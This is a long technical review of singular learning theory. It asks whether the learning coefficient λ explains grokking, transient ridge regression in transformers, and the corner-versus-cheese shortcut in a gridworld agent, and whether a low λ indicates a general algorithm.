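The formula is also accurate only at low temperature, when ε is small compared with the barrier, and escapes are then extremely rare. With *h*/ε = 20 and a learning rate of 0.01, the exponential factor alone gives an average wait of about 50 billion steps, whereas Hoogland and colleagues trained their regression transformer for 500,000. With *h*/ε = 5, the wait would be about 15,000 steps, short enough for an escape to happen during training, but the formula may be inaccurate at such a high temperature. The formula also gives only the average wait, and Wang and Zhu note that the chance of escaping within a training run of fixed length depends on the whole distribution of escape times.

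## Does a network that groks move to a lower learning coefficient?

A network groks when its accuracy on unseen examples rises long after its training accuracy peaks. Training loss stays close to zero during this delay, so the memorising and generalising solutions seem to fit the equal-loss case of the tradeoff, where the posterior favours the solution with the lower learning coefficient, λ.

In small networks trained on modular addition, the estimated λ rises as the network memorises and falls as it generalises. It is less clear that the true λ falls, because the available formulas don't predict a drop and the estimates depend heavily on the sampler's settings.

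### How well the equal-loss case fits

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, describe grokking as a move between two regions of near-zero training loss. They write the difference in free energy between a memorising region *a* and a generalising region *b* as ($\lambda_a$ − $\lambda_b$) log *n*, plus smaller terms, so the region with the lower λ has the lower free energy once *n* is large enough.

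But the population losses are far from equal, and a memorising network isn't at a minimum of the population loss, so $\lambda_a$ is undefined.

A network could memorise the training set at every sample size, but it would have to store another answer for each new pair. A learner that can only memorise guesses evenly on each pair it hasn't seen, which for *p* = 113 gives a log loss of log 113 ≈ 4.73. Its free energy, the running total of these losses, is therefore about 4.73*n* after *n* different pairs. The general solution's free energy is about λ log *n*. If its λ were 500, its free energy would be lower than the memorising learner's from about 690 pairs onwards, ignoring constants. Because the memorising learner's free energy grows in proportion to *n*, no fixed $\lambda_a$ describes it. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*,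 credit Varma and colleagues with a similar idea, that the general solution is more efficient than the memorising one but slower to learn.

The sample size also stays fixed during training. Nanda and colleagues used the same 3,830 or so pairs throughout. At that size, memorising adds about 18,100 to the free energy and a general solution with λ = 500 adds about 4,100, so the posterior would favour the general solution before the first training step. The delay must come from the training process, including any barrier the network has to cross.

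### A network with formulas for λ

Cullen and colleagues chose a network simple enough to analyse. The input marks the numbers *a* and *b* with a 1 in two lists of *p* entries, so there are 2*p* inputs. Each of *K* hidden neurons adds up its weighted inputs and squares the result, and each of *p* outputs is a weighted sum of the squares:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} v_{kj}\,(w_j\cdot x)^2.$$

The network has 3*pK* parameters and trains on squared error with weight decay. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the function unchanged, so each neuron has one free direction and 3*p* − 1 others. If every neuron is active, their contributions are independent and the network fits the whole table, Cullen and colleagues obtain

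$$\lambda = \frac{K(3p-1)}{2}.$$

If only some neurons are active, they replace *K* by $K_{\text{eff}}$, the number of neurons with non-zero outgoing weights.

For the memorising phase, they follow Tian's (2025) account, in which the output weights fit the training labels quickly while the hidden weights barely move. They freeze the hidden weights, which makes the model linear in its output weights. Its λ is *p*/2 times the number of linearly independent neuron responses to the table. When *K* is much smaller than *p*², they bound λ between *p*(2*p* − 1)/2 and *pK*/2.

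The table applies these formulas to their main setting, *p* = 53 and *K* = 1,024, alongside three simple counts.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Memorising, hidden weights frozen, lower bound | 2,783 |
| Memorising, hidden weights frozen, upper bound | 27,136 |
| General, all weights free, every neuron active | 80,896 |
| Half the number of parameters | 81,408 |
| Half the number of outputs on the full table | 74,439 |
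| Half the number of outputs on the training pairs | about 29,700 |

At face value, the general solution is at least three times as complex as the memorising one, so the posterior should put more weight on the memorising solution.

The two figures aren't comparable, though, because one assumes that only the output weights vary and the other that every weight does. Freezing the hidden weights removes two thirds of the parameters from the count. Cullen and colleagues analyse another approximation to early training, in which all the weights move slightly and the network behaves like a linear model. In this approximation, λ is half the number of independent ways in which small changes of the weights alter the outputs. That number is generally as large at random weights as at an exact solution with every neuron active, so the formulas give no drop in λ when all the weights are counted on both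 sides.

The memorising theorem also assumes that the frozen network fits the entire table, so its "memorising" solution would be correct on every unseen pair. For typical random hidden weights, 1,024 neurons can't fit all 2,809 entries exactly. They also fall slightly short of fitting the roughly 1,120 training pairs, so the hidden weights have to change even for the network to memorise the training set perfectly.

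Squaring the sum of two weights produces their product, and products of this kind can build any function on the table. The responses of 1,024 random neurons are therefore independent, so the frozen value is the upper bound, 27,136, and the lower bound of 2,783 does not matter in practice.

The general value also needs a correction. The full table has 2,809 entries with 53 outputs each, or 148,877 numbers, and the learning coefficient can't exceed half of that, about 74,400. The formula gives 80,896, which is too high, because its derivation allows arbitrary input vectors, while modular addition uses only 2,809 of them. Below a width of about 940, the formula's value is within the limit.

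### How many neurons the general solution could use

Each active neuron adds (3 × 53 − 1)/2 = 79 to λ. The general solution's λ would be below the frozen value of 27,136 only if at most 343 of the 1,024 neurons were active, and below the lower bound only if at most 35 were. Cullen and colleagues estimate that the task needs about 2*p* − 1 = 105 independent features. With 105 active neurons, λ would be 8,295, which is between the lower bound and the frozen value.

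This calculation assumes that inactive neurons add nothing to λ, which is usually false. If a neuron's 53 outgoing weights are zero but its incoming weights are not, making any outgoing weight non-zero changes the network's output. This adds as much as 26.5 to λ. If each inactive neuron adds 26.5 and each active one adds 79, the total exceeds 27,136 no matter how few neurons are active.

An inactive neuron can add less to λ if its incoming weights are also zero, but it may still add something. In the linear network with a true rank of 2, adding a third hidden unit raised λ from 18 to 22, although two were enough to represent the function.

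The formulas therefore show that different solutions of the same network can have different values of λ, which is all Cullen and colleagues claim for them, but they don't show that the general solution has the lower value.

### What the estimate did during training

Cullen and colleagues trained the network on 40% of the table for up to 100,000 passes and ran the SGLD estimator on saved copies of it. With *p* = 53 and width 1,024, the estimated learning coefficient rose to a peak and then fell along with the loss on the held-out pairs, though the sampler used only the training pairs. Runs with other primes, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay gave similar curves, but the baseline setup lists only one random seed.

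As the equal-loss account predicts, complexity falls here after the training loss is already close to zero, whereas in the toy model of superposition it rose while the loss fell.

The height of the curve means little. When Cullen and colleagues varied only the tether strength γ and the sampler's step size on a single trained model, the estimates of λ changed by orders of magnitude. The model has one λ, so most of that variation is due to the sampler. They conclude that exact comparisons with theory are difficult and that the sampler's settings must stay the same when comparing networks.

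The strong dependence on γ also suggests what the sampler measures. If the tether is much stronger than the pull of the loss, a direction with curvature *h* adds *n*β*h*/(2γ) to the estimate. The total is then proportional to the sum of the curvatures, which is the trace of the Hessian. At the baseline settings of *n*β = 30 and γ = 5, a direction needs a curvature of at least 1/6 to add half of its full contribution. The chains were also short, so the variance along a nearly flat direction reaches only about 30% of its equilibrium value after 700 steps of size 0.0001. The fall in the estimate could therefore reflect a general decrease in curvature, with few directions becoming completely flat.

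Cullen and colleagues also propose tracking the Hessian trace, an easily computed measure of average curvature near a minimum. They expect both the trace and λ to fall when training moves to flatter regions, so a fall in both would not distinguish singular structure from a general decrease in curvature. A difference between the two curves would also be ambiguous, because a steep direction can add at most 1/2 to the estimate of λ but any amount to the trace.

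Weight decay is a confounder because it shrinks the weights during the same period, and in this network smaller weights mean lower curvature along many directions. The estimate could fall because neurons that no longer matter are shrinking, even if the working part of the network stays the same. Seeing the fall at several strengths of weight decay doesn't distinguish this from a change in the working part.

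The estimate also uses the training loss, while the formulas are for the loss over the whole table. Li and colleagues argue that exact fits to the training pairs generally have a training-loss λ of just under 30,000, whether they memorise or generalise. A true drop would mean that the generalising solution is an exception, where the gradients for different examples are linearly dependent. The estimator's settings are too far from the theoretical limit to establish that.

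### Width, prime and learning rate

Cullen and colleagues tested their formula for the general solution by checking how the final estimate scales. As the formula predicts, the estimate grew linearly with *p* at fixed width and in proportion to the width at fixed *p*. But a regular model with the same number of parameters has a λ of half that number, 3*pK*/2, which scales in almost exactly the same way and differs from the formula by less than 1% at these settings. The test therefore doesn't show whether the network has a singular model's λ or a regular model's.

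They also infer from λ's growth with width that wider networks don't simply contain the small network's solution plus redundant neurons, because λ would then be the same at every width. This doesn't follow if redundant neurons keep their incoming weights. Each one could add as much as 26.5 to λ, so λ would grow linearly with width even if the same few neurons produced the output.

Cullen and colleagues also varied the learning rate. They measured the severity of grokking as the average gap between training and held-out accuracy over the whole run, or zero if the network never reached 95% on the held-out pairs. Severity fell steeply as the learning rate rose, and so did the peak estimate of λ. They suggest that larger steps steer training away from sharp regions with a high λ.

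A simpler explanation for part of the result is that larger steps cover the same distance in fewer passes and so shorten the delay. Cullen and colleagues call their account an interpretation and say they haven't derived it from the theory.

### The 2023 measurements

In a hackathon project, *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) had already applied Lau and colleagues' estimator to one-layer modular-addition networks. According to Lakkapragada, they found that the estimate grew linearly with *p* in networks that generalised. Vaintrob later summarised the work as showing that, in both generalising and memorising models, the estimate tracks the description length of the algorithm the network has learned.

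Linear growth is what one would hope to see from a general algorithm. A lookup table that stores a fixed share of the *p*² entries needs space proportional to *p*² log *p*, which grows by a factor of about 5.4 from *p* = 53 to *p* = 113, while a linear quantity only doubles. But in a network of fixed width with one input and one output slot per number, the parameter count also grows linearly with *p*, so it is more informative to compare a generalising and a memorising network of the same size.

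Cullen and colleagues cite the project for a similar match between the estimated coefficient and the held-out loss during training. A reader commenting on Panickssery and Vaintrob's post questioned whether the coefficient's curve marks the start of generalisation. Over the first five saved copies of one network, the held-out loss rose and then fell sharply. The reader could not find that turning point in the estimated coefficient, which did begin to rise more steeply, but possibly because the training loss was falling. The evidence is therefore stronger that the coefficient's final value distinguishes two kinds of solution than that its curve shows when generalisation starts.

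### The mean-field objection

Vaintrob has since argued that singular learning theory does not explain such measurements. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he accepts that Watanabe's formula is exact for a fixed network given enough data, but argues that real networks have so many parameters that they may never have enough. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee the formula grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

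In Cullen and colleagues' setting, λ = 80,896 and there are about 1,120 examples, so the theory's expected prediction error, λ/*n*, is about 72. Always predicting zero would give an error of only 0.5, if half the squared error stands in for the log loss. The sample is far too small for the expansion to hold around a general solution with every neuron active.

Vaintrob's main example is modular addition with squared error, for which he cites an analysis based on mean-field theory. His description fits the paper by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, whom he does not name. Mean-field theory describes wide networks, in which each neuron contributes little to the output. It treats the neurons as independent draws from one probability distribution over weights, and learning changes that distribution. The outputs are approximately right because the many neurons' errors average out.

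A vast number of different draws of the weights work equally well, so the posterior doesn't concentrate around any single singular solution. To leading order, the free energy behaves as though each neuron had a fixed number of degrees of freedom. That number comes from an integral over the distribution of weights and can be irrational, whereas Watanabe's λ is always rational. Vaintrob reports that experiments with noisy gradient descent confirm the predictions.

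If this is right, a grokking network still moves from a region of high free energy to one of low free energy, but "region" no longer means the neighbourhood of a single solution. Cullen and colleagues found that the estimate grows in proportion to width, which fits each neuron adding a fixed amount at least as well as it fits their formula.

Like the singular account, the mean-field account describes where a Bayesian learner ends up, so it doesn't predict how long a network with a fixed training set will take to generalise. Cullen and colleagues describe Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel's transition as an equilibrium phenomenon controlled by sample size, noise and width.

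Pepin Lehalleur partly answers Vaintrob by arguing that the formula for a nearby singular model can be accurate at realistic sample sizes, but Vaintrob's other example challenges this defence. A two-layer linear network learns a matrix whose mode strengths fall off gradually, like $i^{-\alpha}$ with α between about 0.3 and 0.5, as Vaintrob says they often do in trained networks. Applying the singular formula requires choosing a cut-off and treating the weaker modes as exactly zero. He finds that every such approximation gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy, because no clear gap separates strong modes from weak ones. He states this result without the full derivation, so it is harder to assess than the modular-addition example.

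He also concedes that worst-case guarantees are often much too pessimistic, and he values the measurements. He proposes describing them in physics terms, with the estimated λ as a heat capacity, and dropping the claim that singularities explain them.

Near a singular solution, the estimate of λ should level off as *n*β increases, apart from a small correction proportional to 1/log(*n*β). Vaintrob believes that it does not level off as the theory predicts in the cases of interest. Cullen and colleagues describe a procedure for estimating λ at several temperatures and extrapolating, but their baseline settings list only one temperature. Running that procedure on the same network before and after it generalises would show whether the estimate levels off in each case, which could help decide between the two accounts.

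## When does training replace a simple solution with a more complex one?

During grokking the training loss is already close to zero, so only differences in complexity can affect which solution the tradeoff favours. When the more complex solution also has the lower loss, the formula predicts that the posterior will favour the simple solution up to a critical sample size and the complex one beyond it. Two studies tested whether trained networks do the same, in settings where the researchers knew the competing solutions in advance. Networks left the simple solution in both, but it was the general solution in the regression study and a shortcut in the reinforcement-learning study.

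### Two ways to solve a regression problem

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used a larger version of Hoogland and colleagues' regression problems. The hidden list *t*, called the task, has eight numbers, and the network predicts *y* = *t*·*x* plus noise for 16 inputs *x* in each sequence. Unlike in the earlier work, training reuses a fixed set of *M* tasks. They trained networks with *M* from 1 to 32,768, and one more that got a new task in every sequence.

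A network can estimate *t* from the earlier pairs by ridge regression, which is a least-squares fit with a small penalty on large values of *t*. Ridge regression doesn't use the list of training tasks, so it works equally well for any task from the same bell-shaped distribution.

The alternative is to memorise the *M* tasks and work out which one generated the current sequence. This predictor averages the stored tasks, giving each a weight of $e^{-S/(2\sigma^2)}$, where *S* is the task's total squared error on the pairs so far and σ² is the noise variance, 0.125. After one pair, a stored task that missed *y* by 0.5 gets about 20 times the weight of one that missed it by 1. Because the network memorises tasks rather than sequences, the predictor still does well on fresh sequences from those tasks. It does badly on a new task because it gives most of the weight to stored tasks that resemble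 the new one.

For any finite *M*, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible population loss, because the population contains only the *M* training tasks. Ridge regression, the general solution, has a higher loss and so is less accurate by the measure used in training, though the gap shrinks as *M* grows.

### Approaching the general solution and leaving it

Carroll and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps on each value of *M*, with 1,024 new sequences at every step. To judge how close the network was to each of the two predictors, they measured the distance between its predictions and each predictor's on sequences from a training task. They also measured its loss on sequences with new tasks, which is low only for a network that behaves like ridge regression.

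In their third method, which did not need the two predictors, Carroll and colleagues recorded every saved network's predictions on 512 fixed sequences and found the directions in which these predictions varied most across all networks and all of training. The second-strongest direction separated ridge regression from the memorising predictor. Random walks can produce similar curves in this kind of analysis, so the researchers trusted the pattern only because the loss on new tasks showed the same turning points.

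| Tasks in training (*M*) | Step with lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | memorising |
| 64 | 9,200 | memorising |
| 128 | 14,700 | memorising |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge |
| unlimited | 150,000 | ridge |

Networks trained on only a few tasks went straight to the memorising predictor. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first moved towards ridge regression and their loss on new tasks fell, but then they moved away from it and that loss rose again. Carroll and colleagues call this "transient ridge", and Panwar and colleagues had seen it in 2024. With 362 or more tasks, the networks reached ridge regression and stayed there. Three smaller transformers behaved similarly.

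### What the free energy accounts for

Carroll and colleagues treat each predictor as a region of parameter space and compare the two regions' free energies, ignoring constants. They expected λ for the memorising predictor to grow with *M*, since the network has more tasks to store. With few tasks, memorising has both the lower loss and the lower λ, so the posterior never favours ridge regression. With an intermediate number, memorising has the higher λ, so the posterior favours ridge regression up to the critical sample size and memorising beyond it. With many tasks, the loss gap is small and the λ gap is large, so the switch should come very late.

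They then estimated λ for the fully trained networks with the usual SGLD method. As they had predicted, the estimate for memorising networks rose with the number of tasks *M* and passed the value for ridge regression at about the *M* where the detour began. It stopped rising above 32 tasks, which surprised them. They suggest that those networks may only approximate the memorising predictor.

The comparison has some weak points. The value for ridge regression comes from the network trained on unlimited tasks, but λ depends on the data distribution, and ridge regression may not be a minimum of the loss on a finite set of tasks. The sampling chains for some networks trained on few tasks had not settled. If their loss was still rising, those estimates are too low, and the true crossing lies at a smaller *M*. All the estimates describe networks at the end of training, but the competition between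 solutions took place much earlier.

Carroll and colleagues therefore also tracked the estimate during training. For some intermediate values of *M*, it spiked around the step where the network began to move away from ridge regression. For the larger intermediate values, it spiked little or not at all. By then the estimate was falling in every network, which may reflect the same collapse of weights that Hoogland and colleagues had found, and the fall could have hidden a rise.

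### Too late for a Bayesian learner

The formula explains the order of the two solutions, but the timing does not fit. Suppose there are 64 tasks. After four pairs, ridge regression has four equations for eight unknowns, so four directions of *t* remain undetermined, and each adds about 1 to the expected squared error. After five, six and seven pairs, the undetermined directions add about 3, 2 and 1. The memorising predictor has nearly always identified the task after four pairs, so its error beyond the noise is close to zero. The gap in squared error over these four predictions totals about 10, which equals 40 units of log loss per sequence when the noise variance is 0.125.

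The critical sample size then satisfies *n*/log *n* = Δλ/40, where Δλ is the gap in λ between the two predictors. λ in this network is at most half the parameter count, or about 1.3 million. Even a gap that large would put the critical sample size at about 430,000 sequences, which the network processes in 420 steps. But the network was closest to ridge regression at step 9,200, after 9.4 million sequences. Unless the constants are very large, a posterior based on the same data would have shifted away from ridge regression long before step 9,200.

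Gradient descent was slow partly because Carroll and colleagues raised the learning rate steadily from zero over the first 50,000 steps. Every turning point up to 724 tasks therefore came while the learning rate was still below its normal value. They claim only a qualitative match and say the principle governing training may merely resemble Bayesian selection.

The same arithmetic applies to the networks that never left ridge regression, though Carroll and colleagues list the reason they didn't as an open question. With 512 tasks, the prediction after seven pairs by itself gives memorising an advantage of about 4 units per sequence. Over the run's 154 million sequences, that adds up to about 600 million, while the complexity penalty can't exceed 25 million. So a lack of data probably doesn't explain why these networks stayed with ridge regression, provided that they can represent the memorising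 predictor.

They suggest that the transformer may not be able to memorise, and the smaller transformers did stop memorising at slightly lower values of *M*. The collapse of weights may also have made later change difficult, or gradient descent may not follow the posterior here.

### Other explanations of the same reversal

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced the reversal in three settings: regression, a classification task, and a task in which the network estimates the mix of coloured balls in an urn. They describe the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, with weights that change during training according to

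$$\log\frac{p(\text{memorising})}{p(\text{general})} = a\,N^{1-s}\,\Delta L - \Delta C.$$

Here *N* is the number of training steps and Δ*L* is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is. The complexity gap Δ*C* is calculated from the compressed size of each predictor's code and data. The constants *a* and *s*, and a third constant that scales complexity, come from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions.

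With three constants fitted to 11 training runs, the formula matched the regression networks' predictions with an average *R*² of 0.97. It also predicted that the time before memorising takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, which Wurgaft and colleagues confirmed in the urn setting. Wider networks memorised sooner and had a smaller fitted complexity penalty.

They point out that Carroll and colleagues could offer only a qualitative account, because λ depends on the architecture and nobody can compute it for an idealised predictor. But their own formula differs from an ordinary posterior, in which the loss term grows in proportion to the data. Their loss term grows more slowly, at a rate fitted to the networks. Their result is good evidence that loss and some kind of complexity both matter, but it does not show that the complexity is λ.

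They also found that in the urn task, even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly towards memorising, contrary to an earlier claim by Raventós and colleagues. Some networks that appear to stay with ridge regression could therefore be moving away from it very slowly.

Turnbull and Simon (2026) raise a more basic challenge in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*. They studied kernel regression, which learns a linear combination of fixed input features and so cannot develop new internal structure. As the number of examples grew, their model first predicted from the average training task, then made predictions close to those of ridge regression, and finally moved towards the memorising predictor.

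They explain this by splitting the memorising predictor into polynomial terms of increasing degree. The model learns the low-degree terms first, and the terms up to degree three together approximate ridge regression. The higher terms depend on finer statistics of the particular set of training tasks. On this account, the model reaches the general solution partway through learning the memorising one.

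Because such a model is linear in its weights, its squared error is a single bowl, perhaps with flat directions, and λ is the same at every minimum. The ridge regression solution is not a minimum of this error. The reversal can therefore happen without two competing solutions that differ in λ. It may still have a Bayesian explanation, since kernel regression with a penalty gives the mean prediction of a Gaussian-process posterior. But the order of learning then comes from the prior, which Watanabe's formula includes only in the terms that stay bounded as the dataset grows.

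Turnbull and Simon also trained a 12-layer transformer on each of three sets of 256 tasks with the same mean and covariance. The first set was an ordinary random draw. In the second, they cut the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, to 30% of its usual value, and in the third they removed it. All three networks first approached ridge regression. The network trained on the reduced-kurtosis set began to memorise later than the one trained on the ordinary set, and the network trained on the set with no kurtosis did not memorise during the run.

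All three networks had to store the same number of tasks, so a complexity that depends mainly on the number of tasks does not predict this delay. However, Turnbull and Simon did not estimate λ, which could differ between the three memorising solutions.

The free-energy comparison also treats the two solutions as independent alternatives. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a classification task in which networks ended with a hybrid strategy combining memorised answers with information from the context. Cooperation between this strategy and in-context learning may have allowed in-context learning to appear for a time before the hybrid replaced it. If learning one solution helps the network learn the other, their separate free energies do not determine the path between them.

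### From loss to regret

In reinforcement learning there are no correct answers to predict, so there is no log loss. Elliott and colleagues use regret instead. The regret of an episode is the best expected reward from its starting position minus the reward the agent received. They treat $e^{-\text{regret}}$ as if it were the probability of the episode, which gives the posterior

$$p(w \mid \text{data}) \propto \varphi(w)\,e^{-nG_n(w)},$$

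where $G_n(w)$ is the average regret of policy *w* over *n* episodes. Most of the episodes come from earlier policies, so they weight each one by how much more or less likely policy *w* is to take the same actions. The behaviour of the environment cancels out of that ratio, and the agent does not need to know it.

They then prove that Watanabe's expansion carries over. The free energy around a policy $w_0$ is $nG_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n$ plus smaller terms, where λ now describes the volume of policies with nearly the same regret.

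The proof assumes that no episode can have negative regret. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails for a slot machine that pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, because an episode that pays 10 beats the expected reward of 5. Elliott and colleagues corrected this assumption after Edmund Lau found an error in the original version. For a policy that is only a local optimum, such as a shortcut, the formula also requires a condition on variance that may not hold.

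Regret also has no natural unit. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy and λ unchanged, but it doubles every difference in regret and roughly halves the critical sample size. The formula therefore gives little information about when a switch should happen, though it still predicts the order.

### The corner or the cheese

The test environment is an open 11 × 11 grid with a piece of cheese and a mouse that the network controls. The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, and the reward shrinks with every extra step. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it is in a random cell. Elliott and colleagues call the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese α.

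The mouse goes through the three stages described earlier, here called the drifting, corner and cheese policies. The corner policy collects the cheese when it lies on the way to the corner, which happens in about 29% of the random episodes.

The runs in the table use α = 0.6 and a reward that shrinks by 2% per step. The regrets are calculated by averaging over every possible starting position, assuming that episodes don't run out of time. The λ estimates are Elliott and colleagues' averages over 25 runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

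| Policy | Regret | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting | 0.51 | 28 (6) |
| Corner | 0.37 | 126 (47) |
| Cheese | 0 | 329 (85) |

Regret falls and λ rises at each step, so each pair of neighbouring policies has a critical sample size. Elliott and colleagues checked that their estimate of λ did not just track a simpler quantity. The length of the weight vector rose smoothly rather than in steps, and a test on 23 runs found that the estimate was not a linear function of regret.

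But by the same numbers, a Bayesian learner would skip the corner policy. Ignoring constants, the drifting and corner policies have equal free energy at about 6,100 episodes, and the corner and cheese policies do at about 4,600. The posterior would switch directly from the drifting policy to the cheese policy at about 5,000 episodes, where the corner policy's free energy is about 140 higher than theirs.

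The test on 23 runs also suggests that the posterior skips the corner policy, since λ rose more for each unit of reduction in regret in the move to that policy than in the move to the cheese policy. Changing the unit of reward would alter all three sample sizes but not their order. Yet the mouse kept the corner policy for a long time in training. Either the constants or the errors in λ are large, or gradient descent adopts a shortcut that the posterior never favours.

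After a run reached the cheese policy, the estimate of λ slowly fell while the regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret this as SGD finding simpler ways to represent the same policy, which the tradeoff predicts for solutions of equal loss.

### Changing the training mix

Elliott and colleagues trained 14 or 15 agents in each of twelve settings, which combined values of α between 0.4 and 0.7 with three rates at which the reward shrinks. All the agents began drifting early. The slower the reward shrank, the longer they took to adopt the corner policy. When the reward shrank by 1% per step and α was 0.6 or 0.7, they skipped that policy and switched directly from drifting to heading for the cheese. At 2% and α = 0.7, only some runs skipped it.

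More random episodes make the corner policy less useful relative to the cheese policy, so it makes sense that the corner policy disappears as α rises. The timing of the earlier transition, from drifting to the corner policy, is harder to reconcile with the formula. For a shrinkage of 2%, Elliott and colleagues' fit puts this transition at about step 850 when α = 0.4 and about step 1,060 when α = 0.7. But the resulting reduction in regret grows from 0.116 to 0.151 over the same range. If λ doesn't depend on α, the critical sample size should therefore fall by about a quarter, yet the transition comes later.

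### Why the two studies point in opposite directions

The tradeoff depends on loss or regret over the training distribution, so the more accurate solution may or may not be the general one. With a finite set of tasks, a network that can handle any task has higher loss because it allows for tasks that never appear in training, so the specialised solution is more accurate. In the grid, a mouse that always heads for the corner does worse in random episodes, so the general policy is more accurate. In both cases, training moved towards lower loss and a higher estimated λ.

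Changing the training distribution can remove the penalty for the simpler solution. With unlimited tasks, ridge regression is the best predictor, and the network that got a new task in every sequence never switched away from it. If the cheese is always in the corner, the corner policy has no regret, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues found in 2025 that agents trained this way still head for the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. The corner and cheese policies have equal regret on the training episodes, so more data of that kind would favour whichever has the lower λ.

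## Does a low learning coefficient mean a general algorithm?

A shortcut and a general policy can fit the training data equally well, as in the gridworld where the cheese is always in the corner. If general algorithms tended to have a lower learning coefficient, λ, than shortcuts and memorised answers, a Bayesian learner with enough data would end up with the general policy in such cases.

There is an argument that a low learning coefficient, λ, indicates a general algorithm, but each of its steps can fail. A general algorithm is usually compact, because one procedure handles every input, while memorising requires storing a separate answer for each. A compact procedure uses less of the network and so constrains fewer directions in parameter space, which means that more parameter settings implement it and λ is lower. Since a Bayesian learner's expected prediction error is λ/*n*, a low λ should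 go with good predictions on new examples.

### New data from the same distribution

Watanabe's λ/*n* gives the expected error only on new examples from the distribution that produced the training data. In the coin game that Levine describes, a posterior concentrated on "move right" and one concentrated on "go to the coin" would both have an expected error close to zero on the training levels once *n* is large. The formula would be correct for both, but it does not give their error on levels where moving right doesn't lead to the coin.

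The formula also leaves out the loss of the solution. A learner confined to one region of parameter space has an expected loss of about *L* + λ/*n*, where *L* is the lowest population loss in the region. Suppose region A has λ = 10 and a loss 0.05 above the minimum, and region B reaches the minimum with λ = 200. Region A has the lower expected excess loss with 1,000 examples (0.06 versus 0.2), but region B has the lower one with 100,000 (0.002 versus 0.0501). In the gridworld, the drifting policy had both the lowest estimated λ and the highest regret.

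The general solution does not always have the lowest prediction error either. For the regression transformers trained on a finite set of tasks, the memorising predictor had the lowest population loss.

Many training distributions include the unusual cases that separate a general algorithm from a shortcut, but only rarely. The theoretical λ counts a parameter direction in full however rarely it matters, but the estimated λ counts it less if it affects few inputs. Suppose the loss on affected inputs has a curvature of 50 in some weight. With *n*β = 100 and a tether of strength 500, that direction adds 0.45 to the estimate if it affects every input, but only 0.045 if it affects 1% of them. This agrees with Chen and Murfet's result that estimates barely respond to weak patterns in text. The estimated λ of a network that handles rare exceptions correctly can therefore be almost as low as that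 of one that ignores them.

### One function in different networks

λ belongs to a parameter setting in a particular network with particular data, so the same function can have different values in different architectures. In the linear networks described earlier, the same rank-2 matrix had a λ anywhere from 18 to 50, depending on the number of hidden units. Comparisons between functions change too. With ten hidden units, a rank-1 matrix has λ = 40 and a rank-3 matrix has λ = 44, so the simpler function has the lower value. With 100 hidden units, both have λ = 50.

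A poorly chosen parametrisation can even give the lowest λ to an arbitrary function. Suppose a model of a coin has one parameter *w* and sets the probability of heads to

$$0.37281 + w^3.$$

If the coin's true probability is 0.37281, the excess loss near the best setting grows like *w*⁶, and λ = 1/6. If the coin is fair, the best setting is *w* ≈ 0.503, where the cube has a non-zero slope, and λ = 1/2. The fair coin has three times the λ, even though most people would call it the simpler hypothesis. The low value comes only from the formula that turns the parameter into a prediction. Smooth changes of coordinates do not change λ, but switching between *w* and the probability is not one, because the cube root is not smooth at zero. Two architectures that can express the same functions may not be related by a smooth change of coordinates either.

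Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, objected in a 2023 forum post, *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, that nobody had shown that λ tracks the simplicity of the functions a network computes. Without that link, the theory explains why a Bayesian learner prefers low λ, but not why the preferred functions should suit real problems. Explaining generalisation also requires the premise that the architectures people use happen to give a low λ to functions that describe the world well.

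Some evidence supports a premise of this sort. Mingard and colleagues found that the functions that generalised were already the most probable in an untrained network. But a function can have a large volume in parameter space at realistic tolerances and still have a high λ. Panickssery and Vaintrob's 2023 estimates for modular addition bear more directly on λ. They appeared to track the length of the learned algorithm, though they cover only one task.

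Levine, who presents the theory sympathetically, leaves the point open and says this line of research must resolve it to help with safety. He also poses a problem that isolates one part of an architecture, its input encoding. In a one-dimensional version of the coin game, a model learns by gradient descent to imitate optimal play, and "move right" and "go to the coin" both fit the training data. For linear policies, he says, a theorem shows that the input encoding determines which rule the model learns, regardless of its random starting weights. For ordinary networks of finite width, the answer is unknown, even with two hidden neurons.

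### Programs with unreliable code

Murfet and Troiani study the link between λ and algorithms using Turing machines, where the algorithms are explicit. A Turing machine follows a table of instructions. For each symbol it may read and each internal state it may be in, the table gives a symbol to write, the next state, and a direction to move along the tape. A universal machine can run any such table by looking up its entries.

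Murfet and Troiani replace each entry with a probability distribution over its possible values, and the universal machine draws a new sample whenever it reads the entry. An ordinary program is a point at which every entry is certain. Nearby points are versions of the program that the universal machine sometimes misreads, and their loss depends on how often a misreading leads to a wrong answer.

For entry *i* and input *x*, let $g_i(x)$ be the number of ways in which a single misreading of that entry makes the final answer wrong. Entries that have several wrong values get one such function for each value. Near a correct program, the excess loss behaves like a simpler quantity *H*, the average squared probability of a wrong answer, and λ is the same for both. The second derivatives of *H* are

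$$\frac{\partial^2 H}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j} = 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[g_i(x)\,g_j(x)\right].$$

If the functions $g_i$ are linearly independent, which means that each part of the code affects the answers in a way that no combination of the other parts can reproduce, *H* curves upwards in every direction and λ = *d*/2. λ can be lower only when some parts have no effect on their own or when a combination of other parts can reproduce their effects.

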